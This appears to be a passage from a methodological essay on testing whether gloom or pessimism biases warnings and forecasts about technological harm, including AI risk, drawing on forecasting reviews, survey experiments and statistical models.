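A society's mood affects the value of its warnings, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that 20 of every 100 new technologies are seriously harmful, and that people warn about 15 of them whether their society is calm or gloomy. The calm society also warns about 8 of the 80 harmless ones (10 percent), and the gloomy society warns about 32 (40 percent).

| | Calm society | Gloomy society |
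|---|---|---|
| Warnings about harmful technologies | 15 | 15 |
| Warnings about harmless technologies | 8 | 32 |
| Chance of harm if there is a warning | 65% | 32% |
| Chance of harm if there is no warning | 6% | 9% |

In the calm society, 15 of 23 warnings are correct, so a warning raises the estimated chance of harm from 20 to 65 percent. In the gloomy society, 15 of 47 are correct, so a warning raises it only to 32 percent. Someone in the gloomy society who took its warnings at face value would be far too worried, so correcting for the bias would help. But although most warnings in that society are false alarms, a technology with a warning is still more than three times as likely to be harmful as one without.

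Even if people warned about every technology, a warning would leave the chance of harm at 20 percent. A warning could lower that chance only if harmless technologies attracted warnings more often than harmful ones, which would make warnings anti-reliable in Klement's sense. Perhaps people fear conspicuous novelties such as comic books while overlooking invisible poisons, but that does not follow from their pessimism.

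The example also assumes that gloom produces only false alarms. A society that demands less evidence before raising an alarm would probably also catch more real dangers. If the gloomy society warned about 19 of the 20 harmful technologies, a technology it warned about would have a 37 percent chance of being harmful.

Excessive optimism makes a lack of warnings less reassuring. Imagine a third society, where companies suppress bad news, as lead and asbestos firms tried to, and people warn about only 6 of the 20 harmful technologies and about 3 of the 80 harmless ones. A technology that people warn about is about as likely to be harmful as it is in the calm society. But a technology that nobody has warned about has a 15 percent chance of being harmful, compared with 6 percent in the calm society.

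All the figures are lower for a rarer harm. If one technology in a hundred could cause a catastrophe, and people warned at the same rates as before, a warning would raise the chance of catastrophe from 1 to 7 percent in the calm society and to just under 2 percent in the gloomy one. Whether 2 percent is acceptable depends on how bad the catastrophe would be and how much it would cost to prevent. Extra warnings add little evidence if the same mood prompts them, so a petition with thousands of signatures may be little better evidence than one with a dozen.

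Nobody knows the real rates, because nobody has a complete list of past technologies and warnings. A warning is also only the first piece of evidence about a technology. Suppose someone in the gloomy society puts the chance of harm at 32 percent and then learns the result of a safety test. A result three times as likely for a harmful technology as for a harmless one raises the chance to 58 percent, while a result three times as likely for a harmless one lowers it to 14 percent. The public mood should not change how much the test counts, provided that the people who ran it would have reported the same result in a more cheerful society.

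## Testing past forecasts for the influence of mood

If gloom makes people overestimate the harm that new technologies will do, forecasts from gloomy years should exaggerate harm more than forecasts from cheerful years. Researchers could check this by comparing old forecasts with what happened. No published study appears to have done so for technology, though financial economists have run similar tests on forecasts of company profits. Reviews of old technology forecasts have mostly found that forecasters were too optimistic about whether inventions would arrive and succeed, but these reviews have hardly looked at forecasts of harm.

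### Choosing the forecasts

Researchers should choose their sources and dates before they look at any outcomes, so that they don't just collect famous mistakes. For example, they might take every dated prediction about a new technology from five newspapers and magazines, for every fifth year from 1950 to 2000.

The sample should include forecasts of benefit and forecasts that something would not happen or would make little difference. From warnings alone, one can't tell a gloomy mood from a belief that technology changes everything, because that belief raises forecasts of both harm and benefit. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, mention a rare review that covered both positive and negative forecasts. In 1981, forecasters predicted that nine developments in mental health care would happen and nine others would not. By 2011,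 13 of the 18 predictions had proved right.

The people who decide whether a harm occurred should not know what anyone had forecast. Otherwise, someone who considers the 1970s a hysterical decade might demand more proof before accepting that a warning from 1974 came true.

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, gives the example of a 1964 prediction that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, which is true or false depending on what "reliable" means. A 1972 prediction that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000 is easy to score. The actual figure was about 370, so the prediction was slightly too high. Researchers will have to drop the vague forecasts, but they should report how many they dropped from each period, in case gloomy writers are vaguer than cheerful ones.

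Old forecasts also seldom include probabilities. A writer who said that something "will" happen may have been 60 percent sure or 99 percent sure. One proposal is to infer a probability from the wording, but Muehlhauser wants more evidence that this works before relying on it.

### Relating forecast errors to mood

With a suitable sample, researchers could fit this equation:

error = a + b × mood + noise

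The error is the forecast minus the outcome, so for forecasts of harm a positive error means the forecast was too pessimistic. Mood is a score that is zero in an average year and higher in gloomier ones. The constant *a* is the average error when mood is average, which represents a constant lean towards pessimism or optimism. The coefficient *b* is how much the error rises when mood becomes one unit gloomier.

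The mood score has to come from a time before the outcome and from a source other than the forecasts. A survey of consumer confidence from the month before each forecast would meet both requirements. Word counts from the magazines that published the forecasts are unsuitable, because the warnings themselves would make a magazine count as gloomy. Historians' descriptions of a period are also unsuitable, because historians know which disasters followed.

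Suppose forecasters give harms a 30 percent chance in gloomy years and a 10 percent chance in cheerful years, but 20 percent of the harms happen either way.

| | Gloomy years | Cheerful years |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast | 30% | 10% |
| Harms that happened | 20% | 20% |
| Average error | +10 points | −10 points |

With equal numbers of forecasts from each kind of year, the average error is zero, so anyone who checked only the average would conclude that the forecasters were unbiased. But if gloomy years score +½ for mood and cheerful years −½, then *a* is zero and *b* is 20 percentage points, which is how far mood moved the forecasts although the danger stayed the same.

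This conclusion depends on the outcomes. If people had been gloomier when harm was more likely, with 30 percent of the harms happening in gloomy years and 10 percent in cheerful ones, the same forecasts would have been right on average in both, and *b* would be zero.

Constant pessimism doesn't affect *b*. If forecasters always gave harms a 30 percent chance and 20 percent of them happened, *a* would be 10 points and *b* would be zero. This makes it hard to test versions of the bias hypothesis in which the West has been steadily pessimistic for decades, because a constant overestimate could have many causes, including a shared technical mistake. To attribute it to Western pessimism, researchers would need forecasts from before the pessimism began or from societies that don't share it.

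Economists use similar equations to test whether forecasts are *efficient*, meaning that forecasters made full use of the information they had. In 1969 Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz proposed fitting a line that predicts the outcome from the forecast. For good forecasts the line has an intercept of zero and a slope of one, so that events with a 30 percent forecast happen 30 percent of the time. In the example above the slope is zero, because harms were equally common whether the forecast was 10 or 30 percent. The test would show that the forecasts were flawed, but not that mood was the cause.

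William Nordhaus added in 1987 that nobody should be able to predict how an efficient forecaster will revise a forecast. Someone who knows they will raise their estimate next month should raise it now. Likewise, if *b* is not zero, forecasters could have reduced their errors by subtracting *b* × mood from each forecast. In the example, they would have subtracted 10 points in gloomy years and added 10 in cheerful ones.

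Even a large *b* would not prove that mood caused the errors. A recession makes people gloomy, but it also changes which technologies they write about. Gloomy societies may also act on more warnings and so prevent more of the predicted harms, which would make their forecasts look too pessimistic. Researchers could reduce these problems by comparing similar technologies and recording whether anyone acted on each warning. Moods unrelated to the technology, such as gloom after a natural disaster in another region, would provide better evidence.

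The test also needs a lot of data, because each outcome is only yes or no. Researchers would need about 125 forecasts to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the 20-point effect in the example, and about 2,000 to have the same chance of detecting a 5-point effect. Both figures assume that the outcomes are independent and that mood varies a good deal. A thousand forecasts from 1968 and a thousand from 1974 would compare only two years, and many things besides mood changed between them. Americans' approval of science hardly changed between 1979 and 2018, so it would be almost useless here as a measure of mood.

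### How readily people warn

Many past warnings can't be turned into probabilities. For these, researchers could use *signal detection theory*, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s to study tasks such as spotting aircraft on radar. It gives separate measures of how well people distinguish danger from safety and how much evidence they require before raising an alarm (their *warning threshold*).

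The theory assumes that every technology gives some impression of danger, and that these impressions follow two bell curves, one for harmless technologies and one, centred higher on the scale, for harmful ones. People warn about a technology when the impression exceeds their threshold. *Discrimination*, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations. If it is zero, warnings are unrelated to whether a technology is harmful. The *criterion*, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the centres. A negative value means that people warn readily.

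If 40 of 200 technologies are harmful and people warn about 30 of those, their hit rate is 75 percent. If they also warn about 64 of the 160 harmless ones, their false alarm rate is 40 percent. On the standard bell curve, these rates correspond to z-scores of 0.67 and −0.25. Discrimination is the difference between the z-scores, about 0.93, and the criterion is minus their average, about −0.21.

Two-thirds of these warnings are false, so a critic might say that people are too alarmist. But whether the threshold is too low depends on what the mistakes cost. At the best threshold,

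e^(c × d′) = (harmless ÷ harmful) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a missed danger)

The left side is about 0.82. Harmless technologies are four times as common as harmful ones, so the two sides are equal if a missed danger costs about five times as much as a false alarm. With the same discrimination but different costs, other thresholds would be best:

| Cost of a missed danger, if a false alarm costs 1 | Hits out of 40 | False alarms out of 160 |
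|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 30 | 66 |
| 20 | 39 | 144 |

Someone who thinks a missed danger is 20 times as bad as a false alarm would therefore find the imaginary public in this example too relaxed, while someone who thinks the two are equally bad would find it much too alarmist.

To test for mood, researchers would compare gloomy and cheerful periods. If gloom only lowers the threshold, c should fall while d′ stays the same. For instance, false alarms might rise from 64 to 102 and hits from 30 to 36, so that people missed 6 fewer dangers. That would leave d′ at 0.93 and lower c to −0.82. If false alarms rose but hits did not, d′ would fall, meaning people had become worse at recognizing danger.

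Small shifts would be hard to detect. Even with 200 technologies, the 95 percent confidence interval for c in the example runs from about −0.44 to 0.02. The test also requires a complete list of past technologies, which nobody has.

### Separating bias from noise

Forecasters can make large errors because they lean in one direction, know too little or are erratic. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) developed a statistical model, called BIN, to separate these causes. They illustrate it with forecasters estimating the probability that two tosses of a fair coin will both come up heads, which is 25 percent.

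- A forecaster who thinks that the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time says 36 percent. This is bias.
- A forecaster who has seen the first toss says 50 percent if it was heads and zero if it was tails. These forecasts vary because the forecaster has partial information.
- A forecaster who has seen an unrelated toss, and mistakes it for the first, also says 50 percent or zero. This variation is noise, because it has nothing to do with the outcome.

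In the model, an event happens if the total evidence for it, Z*, is greater than zero. A forecaster perceives an imperfect version of that evidence, Z. Bias is the mean of Z minus the mean of Z*. Information is the covariance of Z and Z*, or how closely they move together, on a scale where 1 means the forecaster knows everything. Noise is the variance of Z minus that covariance.

Satopää and colleagues applied the model to a geopolitical forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. They looked mainly at forecasts made 30 days before the answer was known, and coded every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo. About 19 percent of the changes happened. Most groups gave change too high a probability, though the superforecasters showed no clear bias. Eliminating noise would have reduced a typical group's Brier score by about half, and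 eliminating bias by about a quarter. Training meant to correct biases improved accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise.

Noise can look like pessimism when an event is rare, which matters for forecasts of AI catastrophe. In the BIN model, noise in how forecasters read the evidence averages out to zero, but its effect on their probabilities does not, because a probability near zero has much more room to rise than to fall. An unbiased forecaster with as much noise as untrained individuals had in the model would give an average probability of about 5 percent to events that happen 1 percent of the time. So people can overestimate the risk of rare disasters on average without being pessimistic.

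Researchers could use the model to test for mood by coding the questions so that "yes" means harm and comparing gloomy forecasters with cheerful ones. If the bias hypothesis is right, the gloomy group should have the higher bias. Both groups would have to forecast the same events, as the groups in the tournament comparisons did, so researchers could not simply compare forecasts from 1968 with forecasts from 1974. Both groups would also need to answer many questions. Satopää and colleagues say that separating bias from noise in forecasts of a single event is "arguably impossible", which rules out applying the model to estimates of whether AI will cause human extinction.

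### Optimism in past technology forecasts

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. The list included widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to people's homes, but also months-long human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), eight experts judged the forecasts, and by their average ratings about 45 percent came true.

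Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with "about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, concludes that they were hugely overconfident. If they expected 90-95 per cent of the innovations to arrive, they overestimated the share by 45 to 50 percentage points.

In the 1989 book *Megamistakes*, Steven Schnaars, a marketing professor in New York, blamed errors of this kind on the spirit of the times. Schnaars surveyed dozens of business forecasts and corporate studies, many of them from the 1960s, and found that only about 20 percent were accurate, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Flawed Forecasts*. One study from 1969 predicted that Americans would have 3 million picture telephones by 1985 (passage reproduced in *Quote dump for Megamistakes*). According to Management Today's *Back to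 the future again* (1989), one chapter covers the experts of the Apollo years, who nearly all agreed and found it almost impossible to think outside their own time.

This is the bias hypothesis in reverse, with a cheerful mood making people expect too much of technology. But a chapter about the 1960s can't show that forecasters did better when the mood was worse. In hindsight, it is also easy to attribute a mistake to the mood of the time. For example, *What we got wrong*, from the European Union's security research institute (EUISS), partly attributes a 2012 forecast of more democracy to the mood of 2011, the year of the Arab Spring. The business press also tends to write about products that someone expects to sell, so Schnaars's sources would have been too optimistic in any decade.

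Some of the forecasts were wrong mainly about timing. *How relevant are the lessons from Megamistakes* points out that picture phones did arrive, as a feature of smartphones and laptops. For a company that invested in them in 1969, a delay of several decades was as bad as failure, but the delay matters less to someone asking what technology will eventually do.

The political scientist William Ascher offered a different explanation in *Forecasting*, a 1978 review of American forecasts of population, the economy, energy, transport and technology. Ascher found that accuracy depended more on forecasters' basic assumptions than on their methods, and that they often kept outdated assumptions, which he called "assumption drag". After birth rates fell in the 1920s and 1930s, for instance, demographers expected the American population to stop growing within a few decades, so they missed the baby boom.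 Assumption drag is easy to mistake for mood, because people who extrapolate from a bad decade will sound gloomy however they feel, just as those who extrapolate from the space race will sound euphoric. A regression on mood should therefore also include the recent trend in whatever people were forecasting.

Later reviews found less of a lean towards optimism. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) found that forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early. However, an invention that never appears has no date to compare with the forecast, so a measure of timing can miss the most over-optimistic forecasts. They also tested nine attributes of forecasts, which did not include mood, and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Methods based on quantitative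 trends predicted timing better than expert opinion did, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

The results depend heavily on how researchers score the forecasts. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30 percent of the predicted waiting time, so a prediction made in 1990 for 2000 could be off by up to three years and still count. By that standard, only 14 percent of forecasts for more than ten years ahead succeeded. Kott and Perconti asked only whether a technology would exist by the deadline. They collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020, including some from a novel, and gave partly correct ones partial credit. The average score was 76 percent. But they removed any caveats from the forecasts, and their assessors had to guess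 what the vaguer ones meant.

They also did not count the technologies that forecasters had missed. Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, did look for these when reviewing the 40 "breakthrough technologies" that MIT's magazine *Technology Review* selected between 2001 and 2005. Funk excluded seven as too vague. Of the other 33, four had annual sales above $10 billion by about 2015, while 14 had sales below $100 million. Meanwhile, the magazine had left out eight technologies that did pass $10 billion, among them smartphones, cloud computing and social networking. Its editors were therefore too optimistic about what they chose and too pessimistic, or simply unaware, about much of the rest. (Some of their choices were early rather than wrong. Natural language processing was a modest business in 2015, but it has since produced ChatGPT.)

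Forecasts about computing have done much better than others. Albright's panel judged about 80 percent of Kahn and Wiener's computing and communications forecasts correct, compared with less than half in every other field. Schnaars called most forecasts of growing markets "grossly optimistic" but made an exception for computers. In Kott and Perconti's review, forecasts about information technologies scored an average of 87 percent for accuracy, and those about weapons, vehicles and other physical systems 65 percent. It is often wise to discount enthusiastic forecasts of new technology, but anyone who discounted those about computers as heavily as the rest would usually have been wrong. More recently, forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI's progress.

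Almost all of these reviews concern whether a technology would arrive, work or sell, and hardly any of the forecasts in them are about harm. Someone who wrongly expects a technology to arrive can, as a result, also expect harm that never comes. For example, someone in 1967 who expected companies to mine with nuclear explosives and the fallout to make people ill would have been wrong about both. The reviews therefore suggest that forecasters were often too optimistic about whether technologies would succeed, but they can't show whether forecasters also overestimated the harms.

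### Experiments on optimism about technology

Experiments can test for optimism about technology without waiting decades for an outcome. In *The Technology Effect*, Clark, Robert and Hampton (2016) proposed that people see so many technological advances that they associate technology with success, and so expect too much of it. In one of three studies, they had 147 participants make simulated investment decisions and varied what participants read about the technology. Their results supported the idea, and the effect was more likely when the technology was unfamiliar.

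That result fits poorly with Hanson's theory that people fear change, and it differs from the first aerogel experiment, in which people slightly preferred the older technology. But the questions also differed, since the investors judged whether a technology would succeed, while people in the aerogel study rated its effect on society. Someone can expect a product to succeed and still think the world would be better without it. The participants in Clark and colleagues' research were students, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Optimism for Technology May Bias Financial Decisions* reports that the researchers want to see it repeated with professionals.

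MIT Sloan Management Review's *Evaluating New Technology?* reviews hundreds of studies on the adoption of new technology and reaches a similar conclusion. It describes an unconscious bias in favour of new tools, which can lead managers to ignore human experts and invest in unproven or even unsafe products. If people who buy or build AI systems share this bias, they will tend to underestimate the risks. But citizens worried about society may not think the way managers do when deciding what to buy.

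### Has anyone tested for mood?

The closest published tests come from finance, where researchers have far more dated forecasts with exact outcomes than exist for technology. In *Investor Sentiment and Analysts' Earnings Forecast Errors* (2012), Paul Hribar and John McInnis compared analysts' errors with sentiment, the general optimism or pessimism among stock market investors. When sentiment was high, analysts were relatively more optimistic about the earnings of companies that were hard to value. The sample contained more than 646,000 monthly observations from 1983 to 2006, according to a University of Iowa press release by Tom Snee.

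The analysts do not seem to have exaggerated on purpose. Hurwitz (2018), in *Investor sentiment and management earnings forecast bias*, found better evidence of honest mistakes among company managers, whose forecasts of their companies' earnings also rose and fell with sentiment. Managers were unusually pessimistic when sentiment was low, although they had no reason to push their companies' share prices down further.

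If the same is true of technology forecasts, mood should matter most where there is least evidence, as with a catastrophe that has never happened. But investor sentiment is partly a view about the companies being forecast, so it isn't a purely incidental mood, one unrelated to the subject of the forecast. *Mood and Analyst Optimism and Accuracy* comes closer to testing an incidental mood. Analysts' forecasts were more optimistic near holidays and more pessimistic after disasters that killed many people, and the researchers ruled out economic and market conditions as the explanation.

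The analysts were also more accurate after the disasters and less accurate near the holidays, probably because they were usually too optimistic and a bad mood brought their forecasts closer to the truth. Gloom could likewise make forecasts of technological harm better or worse, depending on how accurate those forecasts are when people are in an ordinary mood, which nobody has measured.

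## Testing present judgments of AI

Researchers cannot yet score a forecast that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, but they can check whether such forecasts depend on things unrelated to AI's dangers, such as the forecaster's mood. They can also score the same forecasters on nearer events. Experiments so far have found a slight aversion to AI on average, which is shrinking and sometimes reverses, but few, if any, have asked people how likely AI is to do harm.

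### Changing only the label

Suppose people read about a system that decides which emergency calls an ambulance should answer first. It makes 12 serious errors per 100,000 calls on average, and nothing about it will change. A third of the readers learn that the system is an AI, a third that it is software from the 1990s, and a third that it is an office of trained staff. Everyone then estimates the chance of more than 15 serious errors in the next 100,000 calls.

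If errors occur independently, the right answer is about 16 percent whether the label is AI, staff or old software, so researchers could see which group was too pessimistic without waiting for an outcome. The bias hypothesis predicts higher estimates for the AI than for the staff. Similar estimates for all three would count against it. If people gave high estimates for the AI but not for the old software, they would be reacting to AI or to newness rather than to machines in general.

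Labels can mislead researchers because they carry information. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) found in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* that the choice among these terms changed how complex people thought a system was and how much they trusted it. Someone who assumes that an AI will behave differently after its next update has a reason to doubt its past record, so the ambulance example rules out any change.

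*Not all AI is created equal*, a 2025 review and one of the largest summaries of experiments, combines 440 results from 76,142 people and finds that consumers responded to AI less favourably by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Robots provoked the most negative responses, and people were warier of AI in transport and public safety than in business. The aversion was smaller in more realistic studies and close to zero in the most recent years. In American polls, however, concern about AI jumped in 2023. People may be getting used to AI products while worrying more about what AI will do to society, so studies of consumers provide little evidence about that worry.

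MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) describes a review of 163 studies, which found that people prefer AI to humans when they think AI is more capable and the task doesn't require treating them as individuals. Aversion to AI was stronger in countries with more education and internet use. That fits the idea that rich societies are warier of technology, though these countries differ from others in many ways.

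One recent experiment found too much deference to AI. For *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong grade, and told them that either a person or an AI had given it. The experts were teachers in Greece, according to Monash University's *AI blind spot*. They corrected overly generous grades about equally often in both groups, but were less likely to correct an overly harsh grade if they thought an AI had given it. This made the final grades 22 percent less fair on the researchers' measure. Teachers who generally distrusted AI would be expected to correct its grades more often.

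Research on driverless cars comes closest to giving people identical evidence of risk. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor* (2026) cites a 2020 experiment by Liu and colleagues in which people wanted automated cars to be much safer than human drivers before they would accept them. The experiment shows how much risk people will accept, not how much they think there is. Most people also believe that they drive better than average, so a car that is only as safe as the average driver seems to them less safe than their own driving. If that is why they demand more safety, the cause is overconfidence in their own driving rather than pessimism about the car.

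People's stated views of AI can also differ from their responses to it. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that British adults thought an article was less accurate if it carried an AI label, but the label had few other effects. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), policy arguments were as persuasive with an AI label as without one. Researchers should therefore ask people for probabilities, and preferably pay them for accuracy, rather than rely on ratings of trust.

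Even a clear label effect might come from opinions of AI in particular rather than from general pessimism about technology. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) found that people were less willing to join a public discussion if AI would help to run it, except those who already thought AI had large benefits and small risks. To attribute a label effect to general pessimism, researchers would have to change how pessimistic people felt about technology and see whether the effect changed too.

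### Changing the mood or the stated age

An experiment on mood could use the same ambulance system. Half the participants would spend five minutes remembering a sad event, and the other half an ordinary day. Everyone would then estimate the risk. If the sad group gave higher probabilities for the AI, mood would have affected the judgment. If its estimates for the office staff were higher by just as much, the cause would be general gloom, not pessimism about technology. A null result would count against premise 2 only if a separate question confirmed that the sad group felt worse.

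No published experiment appears to have done this for the dangers of AI. *Influence of prior and task generated emotions on XAI explanation retention* (2025) came close. Participants spent five minutes recalling an event that had made them afraid or happy, then used an AI system that assessed their attitude to risk. The researchers measured how well participants understood and remembered the system's explanations, but not how dangerous they thought the system was.

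Researchers could also repeat the aerogel experiments with AI by telling some participants that a system dates from 1995 and others that it dates from 2025. Since an older system normally has a longer record, both descriptions should include the same number of past cases and errors. If participants still thought the newer system more dangerous, that would support Hanson's idea that people fear change. However, some might reasonably assume that an AI from 1995 is simpler and more predictable.

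### The reversal test

People sometimes prefer things as they are merely because they are that way, which psychologists call *status quo bias*. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey that offered Californian electricity customers six combinations of price and reliability. Of those with very reliable service, 60 percent chose what they already had, and only 6 percent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. Of the customers with that less reliable service, 58 percent preferred to keep it and 6 percent preferred the more reliable one.

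Bostrom and his fellow philosopher Toby Ord propose a test for this bias. They ask anyone who thinks that more of something would be bad whether less of it would be good. A person who rejects both changes is claiming that the present amount is a *local optimum*, meaning that a small move in either direction would make things worse. Few possible amounts can be local optima, so this person should explain why the present one is. If they can't, that is reason to suspect status quo bias.

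Suppose AI checks 30 percent of a health service's X-rays and the government proposes raising this to 60 percent. Researchers could ask opponents whether a cut to 10 percent would be better. Those who say yes pass the test, because they think there is already too much AI. Those who say no might still have a good reason to stay at 30 percent. The service may have started with the X-rays that AI reads best, for example, or retraining the staff may cost more than the change is worth.

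They might also say that a hidden flaw in the AI would harm twice as many patients. Bostrom and Ord accept arguments from risk, but point out that the results could also be better than anyone expects. Uncertainty is therefore a reason to keep the status quo only if the expected losses are larger than the expected gains.

If many opponents rejected both changes, couldn't explain why, and then changed their minds, that would be evidence of status quo bias. Smiley and Fisher found that people's views of technology depended partly on how much they generally favour the status quo, so researchers could check whether people who favour it strongly are also the ones who fail the test. But favouring the status quo is different from being pessimistic about technology. The test also can't detect a bias towards new things, because anyone who wants more AI passes automatically.

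Bostrom and Ord designed a *double reversal test* to deal with objections such as the expense and disruption of change. Suppose a shortage of radiologists causes a radiology service to miss more tumours, and introducing AI restores detection to its old level. Years later the shortage ends, so keeping the AI would raise detection above that level. If removing the AI would be a mistake, introducing it would probably have been a good idea even without the shortage. In practice, though, the service would have learned in the meantime whether the AI was safe, so someone could sensibly oppose it at first and want to keep it later.

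The tests work less well for the largest questions about AI. They rely on a fixed status quo, but AI will keep improving unless someone stops it, so a person who wants to halt its development is defending the present level of AI and opposing the present trend. Bostrom and Ord also concede that the test is less decisive for very large changes, and superhuman AI would be one. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than they think and that they overlook a way to pass it. The many Americans who say that AI is developing too fast would presumably pass anyway, by saying that slower development would be better.

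### Estimates for other technologies

If a general pessimism about technology affects views of AI, people who expect harm from unrelated technologies should expect more harm from AI too. Researchers could ask for the probability that new pesticides, hydrogen storage and deep-sea mining will each do some specified damage by 2035, and then fit this equation:

AI estimate = a + b × other estimates + c × knowledge + d × arguments accepted + noise

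If the bias hypothesis is right, *b* is greater than zero, meaning that among people who know the same things and accept the same arguments about AI, those who are more pessimistic about other technologies worry more about AI. If *b* is close to zero, general pessimism does not explain why some people worry about AI more than others, but it could still have affected everyone equally.

Holding arguments constant could hide the effect of pessimism. Pessimism might work by making frightening arguments seem convincing, in which case its influence would be attributed to the arguments. Leaving the arguments out would also mislead, because someone who thinks governments regulate all technologies badly has a reason to worry about all of them, and that belief may be correct. Researchers should report *b* with and without the arguments held constant.

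They should also ask about dangers that have little to do with new technology. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) sorted 5,255 Americans into four groups by their answers to nine questions about the risks of AI. The more concerned a group was about AI, the more serious it considered the driving hazards in its community. Because cars are not new, this looks more like a general tendency to see danger than a fear of novelty. But some respondents may simply choose the strongest answer to every question, which could produce the same pattern.

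The same habit of choosing high numbers could explain a result from a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) found, contrary to their expectations, that people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military uses. The researchers suggest that some people see military AI as dangerous but necessary. But both sets of questions used seven-point scales, so people who tend to choose high numbers would score high on both. Asking for probabilities, and including some questions where a high number is good news, would make this habit easier to spot.

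### Comparing countries

To tell whether Westerners are unusually pessimistic about AI, researchers must check that people in different countries use the same rating scale in the same way. King, Murray and colleagues (2004) developed *anchoring vignettes* to check this, in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*. Respondents rate themselves and several imaginary people on the same scale. Because everyone rates the same imaginary people, differences in these ratings show how each respondent uses the scale.

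King and colleagues tried this in parts of China and Mexico in 2002 by asking people how much say they had in government. Chinese respondents reported having more say than Mexican respondents, although Mexicans had recently voted their ruling party out of office. Respondents also rated imaginary people such as Moses, who lacks clean water, can't vote and "suffers in silence". Forty percent of the Chinese respondents gave themselves less say than Moses. When King and colleagues compared respondents' ratings of themselves with their ratings of the imaginary people, the Mexicans ranked higher than the Chinese.

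For AI, typical respondents in two imaginary countries might rate worry from 1 to 10 as follows.

| Person | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Ana expects AI to cause a few minor accidents and seldom thinks about it | 2 | 4 |
| Ben expects to lose his job to AI and thinks about it every week | 4 | 7 |
| Chloe expects AI to kill millions of people and often can't sleep | 8 | 10 |
| The respondent | 5 | 6 |

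Country A is more worried than country B, even though its score is lower (5 against 6). The respondent in A is more worried than Ben, while the respondent in B is less worried than Ben.

The method relies on two assumptions. *Response consistency* means that people judge themselves and the imaginary people by the same standard. It would fail if respondents called Ben anxious but saw their own equal worry as realistic. *Vignette equivalence* means that everyone understands the descriptions in the same way. This might not hold if losing a job is much more serious in one country than in the other.

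The vignettes should also describe worried people rather than dangerous AI systems. A pessimist would rate both real and imaginary systems as more dangerous, so correcting for the vignette ratings would remove the pessimism that researchers were looking for.

*Measurement invariance* is a related requirement for surveys that combine several questions into one score. In a simple model, a person's answer to each question is

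answer = intercept + loading × attitude + noise

A question's loading is how strongly the answer reflects the underlying attitude, and its intercept is the answer that someone with an attitude of zero would give. If the loadings are the same in two countries (*metric invariance*), researchers can compare how attitudes relate to other things. To compare average scores, they also need equal intercepts (*scalar invariance*). Talik, Talik and Grassini (2025), in *Measurement invariance of the artificial intelligence attitude scale (AIAS-4)*, found that the intercepts differed between Poland, the United States and Britain. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) reports signs of a similar problem in a scale used in 56 countries and regions.

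Translation is one cause. The nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues included four statements about the risks of AI, which people rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). French respondents agreed more than German respondents on average (5.43 to 4.91), but two of the statements were worded more strongly in German.

| Risk | German wording | French wording | Germany | France |
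|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | AI will destroy many jobs | AI is likely to lead to job cuts | 4.49 | 5.47 |
| Threat to humanity | Uncontrolled AI will be a threat | Uncontrolled AI could be a threat | 5.03 | 5.65 |
| Loss of control over our lives | We risk it | We risk it | 5.05 | 5.31 |
| Manipulation of voters | AI will make it easier | AI will make it easier | 5.11 | 5.33 |

France and Germany differ by 0.6 to 1 point on the first two statements, but by only 0.2 to 0.3 on the two with matching wording. People agree more readily that something could happen than that it will, so more than half of the apparent gap may be due to translation. The French may also really be more afraid for their jobs.

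Missing answers can also distort comparisons. In the World Values Survey data, Flanders and Nungsari found that how they treated "don't know" answers could change the share of a country's people counted as having an opinion of AI by up to 32 percentage points.

If Westerners still gave higher probabilities of harm after researchers had dealt with these problems, premise 1 would gain some support. The Westerners could still be right, though, because AI may affect rich countries differently.

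### Bad news unrelated to AI

Recalling sad memories for five minutes may not be much like living through a gloomy decade. Sudden events that upset a whole country, such as a distant earthquake or a football team's humiliating defeat, are a little more like it. If one happens during a survey, researchers can compare people who answered just before it with people who answered just after. This is a *natural experiment*, because chance largely decides who is in each group.

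Suppose an earthquake lowers the public's mood by 0.4 standard deviations and raises the average estimate of the chance of an AI disaster from 10 to 12 percent. If the effect is proportional, a fall in mood of one standard deviation would raise the estimate by about 5 percentage points. If mood fell but the estimates stayed the same, that would be evidence against premise 2. A poll of 100 people a day would have 700 interviews from the week before the earthquake and 700 from the week after, enough to detect fairly small changes.

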